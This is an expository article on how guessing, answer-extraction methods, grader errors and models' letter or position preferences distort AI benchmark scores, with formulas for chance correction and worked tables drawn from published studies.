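# Guessing and multiple correct answers as sources of error in AI benchmark scores

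## How a benchmark turns an answer into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare them. The result is usually a single number, the percentage of questions a model got right, which developers and leaderboards quote as a measure of ability. This score can be too high if a model gets credit for an answer it reached through luck, habit or clues in the options rather than by working it out. It can also be too low if a model loses credit for a correct answer that differs from the recorded answer.

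Each question or task in a benchmark is called an *item*. For each item, the benchmark's makers store a *key*, the answer or answers that count as correct. The model reads the item and returns a *response*. A *grader*, which can be a person, a short program or another language model, compares the response with the key and marks it 1 or 0. The score is the average of these marks over all items. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes this process formally for multiple-choice tests and includes a rule for extracting the chosen option from the model's text. In its notation, accuracy depends on both the model and the extraction rule, so the same model can have several accuracies on the same test.

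An item from MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 fields of knowledge, serves as the example in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post from the company that runs that leaderboard. In closed form, slightly reworded, it looks like this:

Glucose enters the muscle cell

- A. through transporter proteins named GLUT4
- B. only when insulin is present
- C. through hexokinase
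- D. through monocarboxylic acid transporters

The key is A, and the three wrong options are *distractors*. A test-taker who picks at random gets such an item right a quarter of the time; with k options and one correct answer, this *chance level* is 1/k. In open form, the item has no options, and the model writes its own answer to "How does glucose enter a muscle cell?" "Via GLUT4" clearly agrees with the key. "It diffuses in through a carrier protein in the membrane" is also true, but the grader has to decide whether to accept it. In the multiple-choice form, the grader only has to check whether the model chose A.

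### Three ways of reading a closed answer

Even a closed item leaves room for choice. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and evaluators can read its answer from the text it writes or from the probabilities underneath. Three readings are common:

- **Generated letter.** The model writes its answer, and the grader takes the letter it wrote.
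- **Most probable letter.** The program looks only at the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the highest.
- **Most probable option text.** The program computes how likely the model finds each whole option, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and takes the likeliest. Some versions divide by the number of tokens to adjust for length.

Hugging Face ran three public MMLU programs, one for each reading, on a set of early models.

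| Model | Generated letter | Most probable letter | Most probable option text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by more than six points under either letter reading and trails it by four under the option-text reading. The programs also worded their prompts a little differently, so the reading may not account for all of the difference. The option-text program scored each option together with its letter. The same problem affects published results. *OLMES* (2024), a proposal for standard settings, describes how readers could find Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B level on one science benchmark according to one reference, and over ten points apart according to another.

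Taking the most probable letter as the model's answer forces a choice among four letters, even when the model would have written something else. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by the answer it wrote. For a Mistral model of the same size, the two figures were 53.2% and 53.6%. The method is a poor basis for comparing these models because it lowered Gemma's score by about 20 points and Mistral's by less than one.

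Models now usually reason at length before choosing an option, so scoring the written answer has become the natural choice, but different ways of extracting that answer can disagree. Molfese and colleagues show an item on what a desert environment is like, with "arid and parched" as option C. The model wrote a few sentences about low rainfall and concluded that the most probable answer "may be C". A search for standard phrases found no answer, and picking the letter with the highest probability gave A. Human readers and a language model trained to extract answers both identified C, the correct answer. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, the model chose D, which was wrong, but every method extracted it correctly.

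They then compared the automatic readings with human readings of 1,000 responses, using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With a fixed answer format, phrase-searching scored 97.9. When the model reasoned freely first, phrase-searching fell to 84.3 and the better of two trained extractors scored 90.3, while pairs of humans still agreed at 97.0. The eight models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may follow format instructions more reliably. Still, when a program misreads a response, a correct answer can lose credit, even in a format that evaluators chose because it is easy to grade.

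### The set of correct answers

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the difficulty of grading open-form answers. For a question Q, let A(Q) be the set of all correct responses. The grader must decide whether the model's response R belongs to A(Q).

If A(Q) has a single member, a benchmark can grade by *exact match*, which gives credit only if the response, after light clean-up, equals the key. Most sets are larger. A sentence has paraphrases, a formula has endless equivalent forms, and two correct programs or travel plans may have nothing in common except that they work. The key holds only one or a few members of A(Q), so exact match gives no credit to a correct response outside the key. Graders can get closer to the full set with a *verifier*, a program that tests whether the response meets the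 task's conditions, or with *answer matching*, in which a language model judges whether the response means the same as a reference answer.

Multiple choice avoids the problem by presenting one member of A(Q) among chosen non-members and giving credit only for that member. This makes grading trivial, but the model now only has to tell a correct answer from the distractors, rather than produce one. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where a rule-based program can check free answers. For one 7-billion-parameter model, agreement between the multiple-choice and free-answer marks was only 0.26 on Scott's pi, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with the options and wrong without them.

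Whether those count as errors depends on what the score is for. They are successes if the score is meant to show whether the model can pick out a correct solution.

### Validity

In testing theory, *validity* is the degree to which a score supports the inference someone draws from it, so it depends on the inference as well as the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns this idea into a procedure: stating the intended inference, gathering evidence for and against the conditions it requires, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. A multiple-choice chemistry score may be good evidence that a model can recognise correct chemistry but weak evidence that it could answer a chemist's question without being given options.

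In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) divide validity into task validity and outcome validity. Their paper covers benchmarks for *agents*, models that take many steps with tools to complete a task, but the distinction applies to any test. *Task validity* holds if an agent can succeed at the task exactly when it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* holds if the grader reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. A score supports a claim about ability only if both hold.

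The Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns the two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into specific checks. Two concern guessing: the stored answer should be complex enough to be hard to guess (O.b.3), and reasoning tasks should be hard to solve by chance (O.h.2). Another (O.b.2) guards against agents that list every possible answer, which works when the grader only searches the response for the right string. To avoid the opposite error of rejecting correct answers, graders should accept expressions equivalent to the key (O.a.1). Where they inspect the final state of a database or website, the key should cover every state that a successful agent could leave behind (O.g.1). The checklist files guessing under outcome validity, but by its own definitions a lucky guess looks more like a failure of task validity, since the answer is correct but doesn't demonstrate the ability being tested,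 though the boundary is blurry in practice.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, includes requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts them as passed if the database ends up unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent could pass some other tasks by printing the whole database, because the output was bound to contain the right string. OSWorld, a test of computer use, instead scored agents too low. Website changes since its release had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on that part of the test by 28 percentage points.

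*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how common the conditions for such errors are. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature | Benchmarks using it at least in part | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
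| Short free response (a few words) | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured response, such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Exact-match scoring | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against an exact answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| A language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Exact match is harmless when the response is a letter. However, 40.7% of the benchmarks scored by exact match alone, and only 18.5% consisted entirely of multiple choice, so at least a fifth of the benchmarks used only exact match even though the model had to write some of its answers. Many of those answers were probably numbers or single names, for which exact match does little harm. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of validity. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately,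 and the sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

### Two errors in one formula

Both errors fit into a short piece of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of items the model really solves. Let *a* be the *false-positive rate*, the share of unsolved items that earn credit anyway, and *b* the *false-negative rate*, the share of solved items that earn none. Then, on average,

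observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The formula is much older than language models. Educational testing calls the two rates "guessing" and "slipping", and *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a study of a physics test, estimates both for every question. In that field, a slip is a wrong answer from a student who has mastered the material, while *b* also covers right answers that the grader marked wrong. In medicine, 1 − *b* is the sensitivity of a diagnostic test and 1 − *a* is its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same equation to language models that grade other models' answers.

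A model that can solve 40 of 100 items has p = 0.4. On a four-option test where it guesses blindly at the rest, a = 0.25 and b = 0, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 55%. On an open test where the grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects three in ten correct ones, a = 0 and b = 0.3, so it scores 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. The first score is almost double the second, although the model's ability is the same. A stronger model with p = 0.6 would score 70% and 42% on these tests, so its 20-point lead in ability would shrink to 15 points on the first and 14 on the second.

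| a | b | Score at p = 0.4 | Score at p = 0.6 | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.25 | 0 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| 0 | 0.3 | 28% | 42% | 14 points |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 43% | 52% | 9 points |

In the bottom row, the model's score of 43% is close to the 40% of items it solves, but the grader misgrades 27 of every 100 items, rejecting 12 that the model solved and crediting 15 that it did not. These errors nearly cancel in the average, but they shrink the gap between the models by more than half. In general, the visible gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from noise, and establishing a difference of 9 points takes roughly five times as many items as establishing one of 20.

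The errors also raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the values in an example from Lee and colleagues, the change from one to the other comes at a true accuracy of 75%. Anyone who knows both rates can calculate the true accuracy as p = (score − a)/(1 − a − b). The classical correction for guessing is the special case in which b is zero and a is the chance level.

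So long as *a* and *b* are the same for both models, and add up to less than 1, the better model still comes out ahead on average. Nothing guarantees that they are the same. Suppose model X solves 50% of the items but phrases its answers unusually, so that the grader refuses 30% of its correct ones, while model Y solves 40% and loses none. X scores 35%, Y scores 40%, and the ranking is upside down. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, separate the two effects algebraically. In the present notation, for models 1 and 2,

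score₂ − score₁ = (1 − a₁ − b₁)(p₂ − p₁) + (a₂ − a₁)(1 − p₂) − (b₂ − b₁)p₂

The first term is the true difference scaled down. The other two terms are zero when the error rates match. Otherwise, they can hide a real difference, reverse it, or create one where none exists.

The method used to read a model's answers can determine whether its accuracy appears to rise or fall, at least for small models. Abbas and colleagues compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model by storing its weights at 4 bits each, and tested it before and after on 2,000 items that offer a correct answer beside a fabricated one. Compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points when the model's answer was taken to be the option whose text had the highest log-probability, averaged over its tokens, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the answer was taken to be the most probable letter. Both changes were statistically significant, and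 there is no independent measure for judging which is closer to the truth.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares judges' scores with the models' true accuracy. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two language models acting as judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both judges were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers when the answers were Gemma's. For one judge, the factor (1 − a − b) was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Inverting the formula to correct the scores, with the same pair of error rates for both models, increased the error and put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind.

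## What blind guessing adds to a score

When the grader of a multiple-choice test makes no mistakes, the false-negative rate *b* is zero and lucky guesses are the main error left. The simplest way to estimate their effect is to suppose that a model either solves an item or picks blindly among the options. If it solves a share *p* of the items and each item has *k* options, it gets one in *k* of the remaining items right by chance. Its expected score *s* is

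s = p + (1 − p)/k

Multiplying by *k* and rearranging gives the *chance-corrected score*, an estimate of the share of items the model solved:

p = (ks − 1)/(k − 1)

Correcting for blind guessing lowers a score of 55% to (4 × 0.55 − 1)/3, or 40%, on a test with four options per question, and to (10 × 0.55 − 1)/9, or 50%, on a test with ten. Lucky guesses account for 15 of the 55 points on the four-option test and 5 on the ten-option test.

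| Observed score | Corrected, 2 options | Corrected, 4 options | Corrected, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −50% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 55% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| 95% | 90% | 93.3% | 94.4% |

The correction for guessing is large for weak models and hard tests, but almost zero near the top of the scale, where models guess on few items.

Educational testing reaches the same number by counting wrong answers. A student who answers all N items, R correctly and W wrongly, gets a corrected mark of R − W/(k − 1). With 55 right and 45 wrong on a four-option test, that is 55 − 45/3, or 40. The correction treats every wrong answer as a failed guess. A blind guesser fails k − 1 times for each success on average, so W/(k − 1) estimates the number of lucky successes. Replacing W with N − R and dividing by N gives (ks − 1)/(k − 1), which is the same as the first correction.

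The multiple-choice format goes back to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, according to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025). Three years later, the US Army was using the format to test recruits. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring rules, traces the usual rule of one point per right answer to Kelly, and traces the complaint that this rule encourages guessing to J. P. Guilford in 1936. On a question with k options, deducting 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer removes the incentive to guess. A blind guess then gains one point with probability 1/k and loses 1/(k − 1) with probability (k − 1)/k, which averages to zero. Students can respond by leaving questions blank, and models that are told about a penalty can respond similarly.

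Most benchmarks require an answer to every item and correct for guessing afterwards, if at all. Because every item is answered, the correction can't change how models rank on a single test whose items all have the same number of options. It only stretches the scale, so a 15-point gap on a four-option test becomes 20 points.

### Luck on a short test

The formula gives an average score, and a guesser may do better or worse on any one test. On a test of *n* items with *k* options each, the standard deviation of a blind guesser's score is the square root of (1/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*)/*n*. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items with four options each, so the standard deviation is about 3.1 percentage points. About 95% of blind guessers would score between 19% and 31%, and a single score in that range is no evidence that a model can solve any of the items. On a test of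 1,000 such items, the range would be 22% to 28%.

Correcting for chance removes the average effect of guessing but magnifies the variation due to luck. With four options per question, the correction multiplies every difference between scores by 4/3, so the guessers who scored between 19% and 31% have corrected scores between −8% and 8%. Luck also affects the scores of better models, though less. If a model solves 40% of GPQA Diamond and guesses on the remaining questions, about 119 of them, luck gives its score a standard deviation of 2.4 points, or 3.2 after correction.

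*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) includes items with different numbers of options, so it sets the chance level at the average of 1/k over all items, where k is the number of options in an item. Two small models, Mathstral and a LLaMA model, scored 21.9% and 31.0% on the multiple-choice items, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored 56.7% and 61.5%. Neither small model scored significantly above chance, so the evidence doesn't establish that either had any ability on these items, despite the nine-point gap between them.

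Scores near chance can also mislead anyone tracking a model's progress during training. *SwaFlow* (2026), which presents a family of small experimental language models, averages scores on six multiple-choice tasks whose combined chance level is 37.5%. Under one training setting, the average stayed between 35.4% and 38.8% for models of all four sizes, across 27 saved versions. Subtracting one of these scores from another would make noise look like gains or losses, so the paper reports the scores themselves, with standard errors. On one yes-or-no task, the models fell below chance to the score a model would get by always answering "no". Unlike the expected score from random guessing, the score from a constant answer depends on how often that answer is correct.

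Scores far below chance usually point to a fault in the grading or the answer format. The research group Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. Even in a single run, 15% would be more than three standard deviations below a blind guesser's average. The models often didn't give their answer in the required form, a line reading "Answer:" followed by a letter, and the grader gave those responses no credit. Correcting 15% for chance would give −13%, which is meaningless because the formula applies only if the grader credits every correct choice.

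Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test. If a model guesses independently in each run, averaging the runs cuts the standard deviation due to guessing from 3.1 points to about 0.8. If it makes the same guess on the same item in every run, averaging doesn't reduce the standard deviation.

### The best of many attempts

Researchers often try many prompts and report the one that scores highest. Comparing that score with 1/k is unfair, because the best of many random guessers also beats 1/k. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers.

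The calculation needs only the binomial distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets at most x of the n items right. All *t* guessers get at most x right with probability F(x)^t, if they guess independently. The probability that the best of them gets exactly x right is F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t, and so

expected best score = (1/n) × the sum over x of x[F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t]

On a test of 100 two-option items, the best of ten blind guessers would average 57.5%, well above the 50% expected from a single guesser. The effect is much smaller on a larger test. With 1,000 items, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%. On a four-option test the size of GPQA Diamond, the best of 10 blind guessers would average about 30%, the best of 50 about 32% and the best of 200 about 34%.

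Yauney and Mimno tried this baseline on six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to make the tasks harder for them. They used 16 tasks with at most 200 items each, and tested up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt for each combination of model, task and number of examples. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of the 288 combinations. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it failed to beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. The ordinary baseline made one 100-item task, identifying films from emojis, look much easier than it was. An instruction-tuned Falcon model slightly beat that baseline, but only Llama 2 beat the stronger one.

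The stronger baseline is somewhat strict because different prompts to one model tend to produce overlapping answers, so 200 prompts give fewer chances of a lucky high score than 200 independent guessers would. It applies only to the items the researchers used to choose the prompt. If they then test that prompt once on new items, the ordinary chance level is the right comparison.

Picking the best of several whole runs raises the guessing baseline by a few points, but picking the best answer to each item raises it far more. Some evaluations allow several tries at each item and count it as passed if any try succeeds. A blind guesser who makes *m* independent guesses among *k* options then passes an item with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^m.

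| Guesses per item | At least one right, 4 options | At least one right, 10 options | All right, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 19% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 76.3% | 41.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 65.1% | under 0.001% |

Five random guesses at a four-option question include the correct answer 76% of the time, and a guesser that never repeats an option is certain to find it by the fourth guess. Counting a question as correct if any try succeeds makes more sense for tasks such as programming, where a random answer almost never works. A majority vote over several tries produces only one answer, so a blind guesser's chance of being correct stays at 1/k for a question with k options.

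Requiring a model to answer the same item correctly several times reduces what blind guessing adds to a score. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a blind guesser has about a one in ten million chance of getting a five-option item right in all ten trials. That figure holds only if the guesses are independent. A model that always picks C when unsure will pass all ten trials on any such item whose correct answer is C, unless the evaluators reorder the options between trials.

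### Partial knowledge and misconceptions

The simple correction treats every unsolved item as a blind guess. A model may instead rule out some options and guess among the rest, or it may have learned something false that leads it to a particular distractor. If *g* is its actual success rate on the items it does not solve, the score is p + (1 − p)g, and the correction recovers *p* only when g = 1/k.

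For a model that solves 40 of 100 four-option items, the results look like this:

| What happens on the other 60 items | g | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always falls for a distractor | 0 | 40% | 20% |
| It guesses blindly | 1/4 | 55% | 40% |
| It rules out one distractor | 1/3 | 60% | 46.7% |
| It rules out two distractors | 1/2 | 70% | 60% |

The same 40 solved items can thus yield a corrected score from 20% to 60%. *Check The Scoreboard* objects that ordinary scoring gives no credit for partial knowledge. That is true of a single item, but over many items partial knowledge raises the score, because it makes each guess more likely to be right. The score mixes this credit with credit for solved items, and no formula that uses only the total can separate them.

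### A guessing floor for each item

*Item response theory* offers a more flexible treatment. It is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The three-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *d* is the item's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones. As ability falls, the probability of a correct answer approaches *c*, the lower asymptote. The equation has the same form as s = p + (1 − p)/k, with *c* in place of 1/k and a smooth curve in place of *p*. If *c* = 0.25, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if *c* is zero.

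This means that when a weak model gets a very hard item right, the answer barely raises the estimate of its ability, because luck is a good explanation. The simple correction instead gives every right answer the same credit.

Researchers disagree about how to set *c*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fixes it at one divided by the number of options, on the grounds that language models always give an answer. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimates it from the data, but finds no consistent improvement from adding parameters to the statistical model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes *c* as covering both chance and success that doesn't depend on knowledge.

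That broader reading fits language models better. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that *c* may reflect a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt, memorised items or learned rules of thumb. A four-option item with *c* = 0.5 might have two useless distractors, or might have appeared in many models' training data. Each item also has a single *c* for all models, so the parameter can't represent one model's habits. Estimating it well requires weak models in the sample, because strong ones provide little information about the bottom of the curve.

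Including *c* doesn't always improve the results. In the same paper, the version with *c* consistently did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On WinoGrande, at one stopping threshold, the version with *c* needed only 70 items, compared with 198 without it, but its average error in estimating ability was larger (0.155 against 0.121).

### Indices that rescale by the chance level

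Correction for guessing matters most when an average combines tests with different numbers of options. Suppose model X scores 70% on a two-option test and 60% on a ten-option test, while model Y scores 80% and 48%. X leads on the plain average, 65% to 64%. After correction, X has 40% and 55.6%, while Y has 60% and 42.2%, so Y leads 51.1% to 47.8%. Correction turns a one-point difference on the two-option test into two points, and a one-point difference on the ten-option test into 1.1. It also doubles the noise in the two-option scores.

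The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 59 benchmarks into one scale for 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores 0. If a benchmark's error rate is known, the index also rescales the highest achievable score to 1. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its items outside the top tier, so a score of 40% on those items would become about 70%.

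The index then fits a curve with a slope and a difficulty for each benchmark but no lower asymptote, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The rescaling corrects for guessing in place of *c*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the approach, had noted that scores on four-option tests typically start at 25% while its curve starts at zero.

The index raises any rescaled score below 0.001 to 0.001, which offsets bad luck in guessing but not good luck. It also takes each model's highest score across settings, which favours lucky runs. Neither step matters much for a model far above chance, and the index admits only models with at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9. On a four-option test, a rescaled score of 0.1 corresponds to a raw score of 32.5%. An alternative on the forum LessWrong, *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*,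 leaves the scores unchanged and starts the curve at the score expected from guessing, which is 0.25 for a four-option exam.

Chance correction is also useful for small models, whose raw scores can look respectable even when they are little better than random guessing. nanochat, an open-source project for training such models cheaply, uses a score called CORE. On this scale, 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, according to nanochat's *core metric*. The project's leaderboard ranks training runs by how quickly they match the CORE score of 0.2565 achieved by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. By February 2026, it listed a run that took 2.76 hours, compared with 168 hours for the original GPT-2.

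Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, now closed, adopted the same kind of scale in 2024 (*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*). Some of its tasks had parts with different numbers of answer options. The leaderboard's staff advised correcting each part's score for that part's own chance level (reply to Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results*).

Other benchmarks correct each item separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of understanding audiovisual art, uses the old classroom rule: on a question with k options, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one, in effect, −1/(k − 1). *FactoryBench* (2026), on industrial machines, extends the idea to other formats. When a model must mark each of four statements true or false, random marking earns half the credit on average, so a raw score of 0.5 is no better than chance. When it must put four things in order, a random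 order places one of them correctly on average, so the chance level is 1/4. FactoryBench keeps negative scores, so doing worse than chance on an item lowers a model's average.

### Chance levels in open tasks

A task without answer options has no 1/k chance of a correct guess, but an agent may still pass it without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks on τ-bench, while the GPT-4o agent passed 35%. The do-nothing agent also passed 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that printed all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

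Requiring repeated success eliminates lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test, but it doesn't lower the do-nothing agent's score. That agent behaves identically every time, so it passes 38% of the airline tasks whether it must succeed once or in every run. A real agent that sometimes fails scores lower under the stricter rule.

Evaluators also can't simply put 38% into the correction in place of 1/k. That would give the GPT-4o agent about −5%, and it would assume that the agent passes every task that can be passed by doing nothing. An agent that tries to help may well change a ticket it should have left alone and fail those tasks. The GPT-4o agent's 35% could mean that it passed none of them and 56% of the rest, or that it passed only tasks of that kind. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show how many of each it passed.

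No formula gives the baseline for an open task, so evaluators have to find it by running trivial agents, which costs very little. A high score for an agent that does nothing also reveals a fault in the tasks or the grader before anyone mistakes the score for ability. On WebArena, a test of using websites, such an agent passed 4.4% of the tasks, partly because the language model judge accepted empty replies when the correct answer was "N/A".

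*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for assessing benchmarks, awards full marks on this point only if the developers state the random performance level for every task. The checklist from Zhu and colleagues includes reporting results for trivial agents, which nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed had not done. The exception was GAIA, a test for general assistants, which included results for a search engine. Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, and it scored 0%.

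## Preferred letters, positions and common answers

The correction for guessing assumes that a model picks evenly among the options when it can't solve an item. Language models often guess unevenly because they have an *answer prior*, a preference for some letter, position or answer that is independent of the question.

Five things can bias the score. The benchmark may have more correct answers under one letter than under the others. The model may favour a letter, such as A, wherever it appears in the list. It may also favour a place in the list, such as the first, whatever letter is there. It may copy a pattern from the worked examples that evaluators often put in the prompt. Finally, short or common answers may have an advantage unrelated to the question.

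### When a preference pays

Let q_j be the share of items whose correct answer is letter *j*, and π_j the probability that a guesser picks that letter. The guesser ignores the question, so

expected score = the sum over j of π_j q_j

Suppose the correct answer on a four-option test is D for 40% of the questions and A, B and C for 20% each. A model that guesses all four letters equally often scores 25% on average, one that always picks D scores 40%, and one that always picks A scores 20%. With k options per question, blind guessing gives an average score other than 1/k only when both the correct answers and the guesses are spread unevenly across the letters.

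Balancing the answer key stops a preference for one letter from affecting the average score, but individual items are still affected. A model that solves 40% of the items and answers A to the rest scores 55% on a balanced four-option test, the same as an equally able model that guesses evenly among the letters. However, it gets every item whose answer is A right and only 40% of the others. If A were the correct answer to 40% of the items in one subject and 10% in another, the model would score 64% and 46% on them, although it knows both equally well.

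The correct answers in MMLU are spread slightly unevenly across the four letters. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report that the correct answer is A for 23.1% of questions, B for 24.5%, C for 25.4% and D for 27.0%, averaged across 57 subjects. Always answering D therefore scores about four points higher than always answering A. For a model that solves 80% of the questions and guesses on the rest, always guessing D instead of A adds less than one point. D's share varies more between individual subjects, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

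### Excluding one letter at a time

Moore and colleagues measured models' letter preferences with a prompt that had no question and four options that all read "choice". They averaged each letter's probability over all 24 orders of the letters. All five models favoured A, wherever it stood in the list. GPT-2 answered A almost every time and scored 23.1% on MMLU, which is exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is A.

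The alternative test Nvr-X-MMLU has four versions of MMLU. In the "never A" version, the correct answer is at B, C or D with equal probability, and the other versions exclude B, C and D in the same way. A model's final score is its lowest accuracy on the four versions. A model that guesses letter X with probability π_X scores (1 − π_X)/3 on the version that excludes X, so its final score depends on how often it picks its favourite letter. A model that guesses evenly still gets 25%, one that always picks A gets zero, and one that never picks A but chooses evenly among the rest gets 22%.

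| Model | MMLU | Never A | Never B | Never C | Never D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

Every model scored lowest on the version where A was never correct, so that score is also its final score. Llama 3 led SOLAR by one point on MMLU and by almost six on the new test. Part of that wider lead reflects guessing habits, because taking the lowest score removes lucky points from a model that favours one letter but not from one that guesses evenly. If two models each solve 40% of the items and guess the rest, one that always guesses A scores 40% and one that guesses evenly scores 55%. The models had at most about 11 billion parameters and saw no worked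 examples.

Moore and colleagues also tried to avoid comparing letters. They put each letter into the prompt in turn ("answer choice A is the ...") and compared the probability that the next word was "best". This weakened the link between letter preference and accuracy in most models, but cut Llama 3's MMLU score from 57.4% to 34.1%.

### Letters or positions

Moving every correct answer to the same position gives stronger evidence of the preference. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, as part of a study of 20 models.

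| Model | Original keys | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

When every correct answer is moved to option A, LLaMA-30B outscores GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leads it by 14 points on the original MMLU test. Averaged over four such runs, one for each option, LLaMA-30B scores 53.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 67.2%, almost the same as their original scores. MMLU's correct answers are spread evenly enough across the four options that the models' preferences nearly cancel out.

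Moving an answer from A to D changes both its letter and its position, so Zheng and colleagues tested the two effects separately. They calculated each letter's *recall*, the share of items the model gets right when that letter is the correct answer, and used the standard deviation of the recalls as a measure of bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that preference for letters was the main cause and that preference for positions was weaker and less regular. However, removing the letters left the bias pronounced in LLaMA-30B and slightly increased it in two Llama 2 models.

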